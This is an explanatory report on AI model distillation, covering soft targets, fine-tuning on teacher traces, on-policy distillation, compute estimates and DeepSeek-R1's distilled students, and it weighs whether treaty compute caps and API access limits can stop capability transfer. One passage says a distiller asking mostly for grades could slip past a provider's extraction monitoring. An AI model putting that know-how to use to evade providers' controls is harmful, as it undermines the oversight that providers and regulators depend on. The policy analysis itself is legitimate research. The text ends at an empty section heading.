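# Distilling frontier model outputs into open-weight models: how much capability transfers, and whether access restrictions can stop it

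## What is distillation, and why does it matter for limits on training runs?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A laboratory with few computer chips can also use it to improve its model with answers from a model that another company, even one in another country, built at great expense. Distillation therefore matters for any international agreement that tries to restrain AI by limiting how much computation a training run may use.

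In distillation, the student model is roughly in the position of a pupil with a book of worked solutions. The mathematician who wrote the book may have spent years finding the methods. A pupil who already knows some algebra can learn a good part of them in weeks, but will probably struggle with kinds of problems the book leaves out. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, prefers the comparison with a mentor. That slightly overstates the teaching in the simplest form of distillation, where the student only copies finished answers and gets no feedback on its own attempts.

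### How developers build and release a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's output comes close to what the developers want. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so copying them copies the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive.

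The first stage of training is pretraining, in which developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller amounts of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a set of example responses. In reinforcement learning, it tries things and the training process rewards what works. Distillation mostly belongs to this later stage. The example responses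 come from a teacher model instead of people, and the student is often a base model whose pretraining someone else has already paid for.

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered straight away gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. A student can learn much more from a trace like that than from the two-word answer alone, because the trace also shows the method.

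Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The weights of a closed model stay on the provider's servers, and customers use it through a website or a paid API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive responses. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their strongest models closed.

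The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ a second. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Where the idea came from

The name "distillation" dates from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who wanted to make models cheaper to run. The best results at the time often came from ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, but an ensemble is too slow and expensive to serve to millions of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could acquire what an ensemble had learned. Hinton and colleagues credited that work and proposed a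 better method.

Hinton and colleagues started from the idea that a model's wrong guesses carry information. A network that sorts pictures gives a probability to every label, including the ones it rejects. It may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still rate that many times more likely than a carrot. Ordinary training data lacks this information because it gives only one correct label per picture. The researchers therefore trained the small model to match the large model's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

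The difficulty is that a good teacher is nearly certain, and the interesting probabilities are minute. Their remedy was to flatten them. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible label i and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T evens the probabilities out. Take a handwritten 2 that, in the teacher's estimate, has one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At T = 1 these figures have almost no effect on the student's training. At T = 20 the 3 gets half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third, so a single image now teaches the student that this 2 looks rather like a 3 and somewhat less like a 7.

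Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. When they removed every 3 from the small network's training material, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had raised one constant that made it too reluctant to answer "3". They chose that correction using the test results, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic, but the small network could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits. On a speech recogniser similar to the one in Android phones, one distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy improvement gained by combining ten models.

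Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* reports that a conference rejected the paper. Interest in distillation grew as models got larger. Pretraining is a one-off expense, but a provider pays for computation every time a model answers, and a large model costs more per answer than a small one. Google, OpenAI and Amazon now sell distillation as a service.

Full soft targets require the teacher's internal probabilities, which an outsider who can only send questions to a closed model does not have. Quanta Magazine concludes that nobody can secretly distil a closed model in the strict sense of training on soft targets, but adds that an outsider can still train a student on the teacher's answers to their questions. Nearly all of the present dispute is about this looser practice, which this report also calls distillation, following common usage.

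### Distillation with and without permission

Distillation works much the same way whoever uses it, but distillers differ in whether they have permission, how much of the teacher model they can see, and whether anyone can stop them.

A company can distil its own model without anyone's permission or serious objection, and it has full access to the model's weights, output probabilities and reasoning traces. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this practice as routine among leading laboratories in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They do it to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

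With an open-weight teacher, outsiders have nearly the same advantages, provided that the licence allows them to train other models on its outputs. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller model that other developers distilled in 2019 from BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. Businesses and researchers used DistilBERT widely. Its developers could run BERT on their own hardware as often as they liked, with no provider monitoring their use. The safety report notes that, in general, nobody can recall open-weight models after release, and people can use them where no one is monitoring.

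The contested practice is unauthorised distillation, which means distilling a rival's closed model against its terms. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Breaking a company's terms is different from breaking the law, and Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal. American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation in September 2026, but they called the technique itself "legitimate and useful" in an advisory quoted in Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). American official documents use words such as "malicious" or "illicit" for unauthorised distillation, and Anthropic refers to "distillation attacks".

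The situations also mix. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used a closed American model to further train an open-weight Chinese one. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled only 10,750 bilingual examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

A provider controls access to the teacher only when the teacher is a closed model. The provider sees each request and can refuse to answer it.

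### Why a limit on training runs can miss it

A training cap is a limit, set by an agreement, on the FLOP that a single training run may use. Its advocates would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to define and to check, since large runs need thousands of expensive chips that are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them give a figure, and the level at which they would ban a run outright ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

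The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

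Distillation runs can be far smaller than that. The NovaSky lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that its reasoning model Sky-T1 cost under $450 to train and achieved results similar to those of a much larger open model. Assuming all of that money went on renting H100s at two or three dollars an hour, the run used less than 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the level at which oversight would begin under even the strictest proposal, and less than a thousandth of the level at which that proposal would ban training. The safety report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

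A defender of caps would point out that the $450 did not pay for the base model the lab started from. A cap would still limit pretraining, and a state that could not pretrain a good base model would have nothing to fine-tune. But, as Scher and colleagues recognised, this defence does not cover models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Since no treaty can recall those weights, the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that exist when it enters into force. That would stop large modifications, but a run the size of Sky-T1's would use less than a hundredth of the limit.

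Barnett says a cap can work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips to train and whatever people can train below the limit stays harmless. Distillation makes the second condition harder to meet, because a student's abilities depend partly on the computation used to train its teacher, which isn't counted in the student's total. Barnett's regime would also let people keep using existing AI systems, on the ground that these are not yet catastrophically dangerous, so providers would still sell potential teachers' outputs to any customer they accept. How much the cap restrains a state would then depend partly on whether its developers can get outputs from the strongest models.

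*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares distillation with ordinary training on data at equal computing budgets. Distillation often does better if the teacher's training is left out of the budget because someone else has already done it. When the same developer has to train the teacher too, ordinary training is more efficient. The safety report notes that distillation cannot push past the best existing models by itself, since it needs a teacher. It can, however, spread their abilities faster, even when those models are closed.

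The effect of distillation therefore depends on which states a cap on training runs binds. If every state kept to the cap, no much stronger teacher models should appear (better algorithms aside), and distillation would mainly spread abilities that already existed when the agreement was signed. If the cap bound one state while its rivals kept training larger models, the available teachers would improve every year, and the capped state's student models could improve with them. American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China already resemble this one-sided cap. Reuters judges that distillation could undercut these controls but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that extracting answers on a large scale also takes advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for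 the controls.

How well a cap on training runs holds up against distillation depends on two empirical questions: how much of a teacher model's ability a student model gains from its outputs, and whether restricting access to the strongest models would stop this. If students learn little beyond the teacher's style and a few narrow skills, access hardly matters and a cap need not account for distillation. If they learn most of what the teacher can do, a cap on one state works only as well as the controls on who can query the teacher, and no such controls cover models whose weights are already public.

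## How is a model trained on a stronger model's outputs, and how much computing does it take?

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer chooses prompts, collects responses from the stronger model (the teacher), throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. The fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the student's base model. In newer methods, the teacher grades the student's own attempts. Some skill can also pass from one model to another without any training.

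### From prompts to training examples

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described this process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. It assembled about 800,000 examples to train R1, then reused them to train smaller models. An outsider distilling a closed model would follow much the same steps, but would buy the responses instead of generating them.

The most useful prompts have answers that a computer can check. Nearly half of DeepSeek's examples were maths problems, and about a quarter were programming tasks. For programming, DeepSeek took 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. The official tests for these problems aren't public, so DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek dropped any test that known correct solutions failed, then picked the remaining tests that caught errors in wrong solutions.

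The developer then gives the teacher each prompt several times. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts differ, and some succeed where others fail. One problem in DeepSeek's data is to find the whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. In its trace, the model works out that n⁴ + 289 has to be a perfect square, rechecks its steps because the result looks too simple, and arrives at n = 12, where the square root is 145. A checking program only has to compare the final 12 with the known answer, but the student trains on the whole trace, including the rechecking.

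DeepSeek kept only correct responses to its reasoning questions. Where no simple rule could check a response, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. DeepSeek also dropped responses that mixed languages or rambled. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. A filter on final answers will let through some responses that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen team used a stricter filter when it fine-tuned its Qwen2.5 models on more than a million examples, keeping only responses that all of its automatic scoring systems rated flawless, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

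### What the student learns to match

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's responses become more probable. For one example, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that token after reading everything before it. If the student already gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the student gives it 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most at the points where the teacher did something the student would not have done.

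A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train on more than the chosen token. This is the soft-target method of Hinton and colleagues, applied to every position in a text. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

where q is the teacher's probability for a token v, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which in Qwen2.5 has about 152,000 ordinary tokens. The divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

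Suppose that, partway through an algebra problem, the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 60%, "expand" 30% and "substitute" 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The divergence is about 0.5, and training on it pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A developer who has only the teacher's text sees a single word, say "factor". The loss is then −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and training on it pushes the student towards "factor" without showing that the teacher gave "expand" a 30% probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only text is available, the teacher's distribution is reduced to the sampled token and the divergence loss becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

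An API normally permits only this ordinary fine-tuning, because most leading closed models do not expose the scores they use to choose each token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

If the teacher's probabilities are withheld, a developer can still learn about them from sampled text, though with more noise. If a developer could sample the teacher a hundred times at the same point in the algebra problem, "factor" would come up about sixty times. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective as training on the probabilities. Because the estimate is noisier, a developer who has only text should need more of it to learn the same thing.

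### The student writes and the teacher marks

When a student model trains only on a teacher's finished responses, its errors can compound in long answers. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would never have made, nothing in its training has prepared it for what comes next. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, where the player learns from their own positions but finds out only at the end whether they won.

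On-policy distillation tries to fix both problems by having the student write the response and the teacher score every token of it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model's "policy" is its way of choosing what to do next. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) defines distillation as off-policy when the training text comes from the teacher and on-policy when it comes from the student.

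The score for each token is usually

log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)

which is the student's log-probability for the token it wrote minus the teacher's. Its average over the student's own choices is the KL divergence with the two models swapped round, D(p ‖ q), or reverse KL. In the algebra example, a student that writes "substitute" pays a penalty of log(0.5/0.1), about 1.6, because the teacher thought the word unlikely. Ordinary (forward) KL mostly penalises the student for neglecting the teacher's favourite words. Reverse KL mostly penalises it for writing words the teacher would avoid.

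Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. A small student model treated it as an arithmetic problem. A much larger teacher, which accounted for the ice melting, gave low probabilities to the words that began each misguided phrase, so those words received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from what the student had already written. Reinforcement learning would have indicated only that the answer was wrong.

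On-policy distillation also takes less computing from the teacher, because scoring a text takes a single pass through the model, while writing one takes a pass for every token. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 400,000 traces written by another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition. The company extrapolated that the same method would need about 2 million traces to reach 70%. On-policy distillation reached 70% after the teacher scored the student's attempts at about 77,000 prompts. This took about a ninth of the computing estimated for training on the 2 million traces, or a thirtieth if writing the traces is included. Both fractions depend on the extrapolation, the ten-point difference is three problems out of thirty, and the company sells a training service that supports the method. However, the Qwen team had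 already reported a similar result. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to raise a small model from 55% to 67.6% on the same test, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

Thinking Machines trained a student on a single maths problem. The student wrote 5,120 attempts, the teacher scored them all, and the student then roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. The teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning, so the student only had to learn a way of working it was already capable of. Still, the number of different questions a distiller asks can be a poor guide to how much the student learns.

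*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested four models and found that on-policy distillation from several teachers had no consistent advantage over carefully tuned fine-tuning on the teachers' responses. For an 8-billion-parameter student, on-policy distillation took about 15 times as many GPU-hours on one set of tasks and 23 times as many on another. These results don't directly contradict those of Thinking Machines, which improved a single skill rather than combining several specialists in one student. But they suggest that part of the method's reported advantage comes from weak baselines. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already met in training.

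Developers have adopted on-policy distillation anyway. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. More than ten of these specialists then teach one final model, the student. For every token the student writes, the teacher supplies its probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Scoring only the token the student chose, as Thinking Machines did, takes less computing, but DeepSeek considers it noisy and often unstable. Storing all the probabilities would take far too much space, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities from it. Smaller developers can use the method too. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an open-source version, which its developers tested on a single machine with eight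 Nvidia chips.

All these systems need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. DeepSeek has them because the teachers are its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight teacher. *SODA* (2026) notes that such methods do not work on closed APIs that return only text.

### The teacher as grader

An outsider can still get feedback on the student's attempts by asking the teacher to grade them, even if the teacher is a closed model. DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3 this way, both to label responses correct or incorrect and to judge general helpfulness, where there is no right answer to check. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled so that position would not bias the verdict. DeepSeek then trained a separate reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used its scores to guide R1's reinforcement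 learning.

Graders can also use a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the DeepSeek-V4 models learn from rubric-based grades that they produce themselves. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version for a teacher that returns only text. The teacher and student each answer a prompt several times, and the student's answers are scored using feedback based on the teacher's. Another approach trains an extra model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student when the extra model mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

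A reasoning trace runs to thousands of tokens, but a grade can be a single word. A provider that looked for customers extracting large amounts of text could therefore miss a distiller who mostly asks for grades.

### Transfer without training

A weaker model can gain some of a stronger model's skill without any change to its own weights. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solve a set of problems and write short notes on the methods it used. Each note begins with a line on when it applies, followed by the advice. When Opus got a problem wrong, it saw the correct answer and rewrote its notes. Given a new problem, a weaker model reads only the first line of each note and picks the notes that look useful. It then reads those notes in full before answering.

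The researchers tested this on four kinds of task. With the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rose from 59% to 71% on spatial reasoning. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% without notes, and Haiku with notes cost 60% as much to run. Haiku also rose from 50% to 68% on matching columns between data tables. It did not improve on a word-grouping puzzle or on competition maths, even though maths was where Opus had its largest lead over it. The notes also helped Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from outside the Claude family, which went from 73% to 80% across the four tasks, with nearly all of the gain coming from the table task.

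Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that a note helps when it applies to many problems and supplies a step the student would otherwise skip. On the spatial task, Haiku's most-used note was an instruction to count the corners of each region, and with the notes Haiku traced the boundaries of shapes twice as often. In maths the notes were too specialised, and Haiku chose none on 75% of runs. The notes seem to have transferred good procedure to a model that could already carry it out. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 119 test problems in one benchmark, all of them answerable in a single reply. But the method uses no training FLOP, so a limit on training compute would not restrict it. Using the notes made Haiku's answers about 75% more expensive because it had more to read.

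Weight merging also avoids training, but it requires the teachers' weights, which API customers can't see. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialist models by solving directly for weights that reproduce, layer by layer, what each specialist would have computed on its own inputs. For a single layer, this is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution.

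### What the computing adds up to

The usual estimate for the computing in a training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, or weight, to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

If a student model has 32 billion parameters and trains on 800,000 reasoning traces (the number DeepSeek used) of 5,000 tokens each, one pass over the 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 chip running at full speed would need nine days. If the base model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, which is 4,500 times as much computing and would take the same chip 110 years.

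The ratio depends only on the number of tokens, since the model is the same size in both cases and a token written by a teacher takes as much computing to train on as a token from the internet. Distillation takes little computing because a few billion of the teacher's tokens are enough to make a large difference to a model already trained on trillions.

The assumed trace length fits DeepSeek's published dataset, which has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. The assumption of one pass is too low, because DeepSeek trained its smaller models on the data for two or three passes. That raises the student's total to between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and pretraining takes 1,400 to 2,100 times as much. Traces can also be longer. Thinking Machines' estimate for its 400,000 traces implies roughly 20,000 tokens each, if the company used the same formula and a single pass.

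The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pretraining dataset for the whole series, so applying that figure to the 32-billion-parameter model is an assumption. If that model trained on only half as many tokens, all the ratios would halve. Newer base models have trained on more. DeepSeek pretrained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. That model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

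The computing the teacher uses to write the traces is harder to estimate. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would use about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 4 billion tokens, half as much as one pass of the student's training. The actual total is higher because the teacher also writes the responses that the developer discards. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000, to create its fine-tuning data. That would be 1.8 × 10²² FLOP if its chips had run at the H100's full speed throughout, but chips generating text usually run well below full speed.

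| Step | Tokens | FLOP | Pretraining is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one pass over 800,000 traces of 5,000 tokens | 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 4,500 |
| Student, two to three passes at DeepSeek's published lengths | 9–13 billion | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,400–2,100 |
| Teacher writing the traces, no discards | 4 billion | about 4 × 10²⁰ | 9,000 |
| Teacher writing the traces, upper estimate from DeepSeek's GPU-hours | – | 1.8 × 10²² | 190 |
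| Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter base | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

Generating the teacher's outputs and training the student on them for three passes takes well under 1% of the computing used for pretraining, even at the upper estimate for the teacher. If on-policy distillation took 23 times as much computing as one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, pretraining would still take about 200 times as much as the distillation. When the teacher is a closed model, the provider's chips generate the outputs, so the distiller's own total excludes that computing.

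### A pretraining run that somebody else paid for

The student benefits from the teacher's later training as well as the base model's pretraining. DeepSeek used 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, compared with 5,000 for the fine-tuning data. Thinking Machines' explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing on search, trying many small variations on a strategy until some of them work. Distillation skips the search and teaches only the resulting strategy.

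Pretraining doesn't compress in the same way, and Thinking Machines considers it very difficult to distil because it involves so much information. One of the company's experiments gives some evidence of the difference. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer only 18% of questions about the company's internal documents. Training on the documents raised this to 43% but cut the model's instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When some ordinary chat was mixed into the training, the model scored 36% on the documents and 79% on following instructions, and on-policy distillation from the original model then raised these scores to 41% and 83%. The model learned most of its new facts from the documents, and distillation mainly restored its earlier behaviour.

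A developer could in principle pretrain a new model entirely on a teacher's text. The Qwen team included some text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. But replacing all 18 trillion tokens of that data would mean obtaining 4,500 times as many tokens as in the worked example, and training on them would still take 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the strictest proposed treaty would allow for any training run. Distillation therefore takes little computing only if the developer starts with a good base model. Anyone can download the Qwen2.5 base models, including the 32-billion-parameter one.

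## What did the DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen and Llama models show, and could others repeat it?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on R1's outputs. The best of them came close to R1 on competition maths. Within weeks, outside researchers got a large part of the same improvement from 1,000 examples or fewer. Those results suggest that distillation can work with even less data, but also that the student models already had much of the skill before this training.

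### Six students of one teacher

DeepSeek started from four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. It fine-tuned each one on its 800,000 examples but did no reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that this could improve them substantially.

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the students use all of theirs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of reasoning models, describes the project as transferring R1's outputs into standard models of this simpler kind. This difference in design did no harm because the students learned only from text.

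DeepSeek tested the students on five benchmarks. AIME 2024 is the thirty-problem maths exam from the last section, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, on which specialists with PhDs score about 70%. LiveCodeBench has recent programming problems. The Codeforces rating estimates how a model would rank in programming contests, and R1's rating of 2029 is higher than those of 96% of human contestants.

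DeepSeek's comparison does not include the students' scores before distillation. For the 32-billion-parameter model, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough baseline because it reports scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek started from the base model instead.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
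|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
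| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, undistilled (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

Measured from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores, distillation closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA. GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, so the smaller gain there is what one would expect if student models mainly learn how to work through problems.

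All six students trained on the same examples, so the differences between them come from the underlying models. Scores mostly rise with size, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama student does slightly worse on AIME than the largest Qwen student, which is less than half its size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, built on a version specialised for maths, beats the slightly larger Llama student on both maths tests but only ties with it on science.

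DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperforms "the best closed-source models". The model beat only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer without a long reasoning trace, and only on the two maths tests and the Codeforces rating. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, scored 79.2% on AIME. On the science questions and LiveCodeBench, the smallest distilled model was far behind both GPT-4o and Claude.

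The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's first reasoning models, on every test in the table except Codeforces. OpenAI had released o1-mini only four months earlier.

Small students can also make up for some of their weakness by answering repeatedly. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, which is higher than R1's average for a single attempt. The same method raised R1 to 86.7%, but GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A cap on training compute does not count this extra computing, because it happens when the model is in use.

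The AIME 2024 scores probably overstate the distilled models' ability. DeepSeek filtered its own training data for text that overlapped with the tests, but it admits that the filter misses paraphrases, and it had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta used to train the base models. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released the models, Muennighoff and colleagues list R1 at 70.0% and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model at 49.6%. That gap is 20 points, compared with 7 on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's table.

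### The same base, trained two ways

The most informative experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* compares two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into one and trained the other by reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher, on maths, programming and science problems. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), keeps this comparison in its supplementary information.

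| Training of the same 32B base | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The copy without a teacher trained for more than 10,000 steps. At each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million attempts. It ended up level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. The distilled copy trained on 800,000 worked examples, going through each two or three times, and beat both models on every test.

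Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, training provides no information about how to solve it. A larger base model succeeds more often, which gives training more correct answers to reinforce. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful gains on AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters improved clearly.

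R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, had to discover by trial and error reasoning habits that the distilled models could learn from examples. It started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME, and reached 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone. One habit it developed was writing "wait" before rechecking a step. The word hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000, whereas a distilled model sees it in its first batch of examples.

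DeepSeek ran the experiment on only one base model, and the GPU-hour total for the distilled copy leaves out the hours spent on R1. The two copies also trained on different data, since a quarter of the distillation examples covered general tasks. A better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap, although the Qwen team's later comparison on a small model, described in the last section, also favoured learning from a teacher. DeepSeek did not try distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which it expected to work better than distillation alone.

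DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model that Alibaba released in August 2024. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A small base model can therefore improve without a teacher if its pretraining included enough maths. DeepSeek picked this model because it came out before o1, so its pretraining data could not have contained reasoning traces copied from models like o1.

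### Repeating it with a thousand examples

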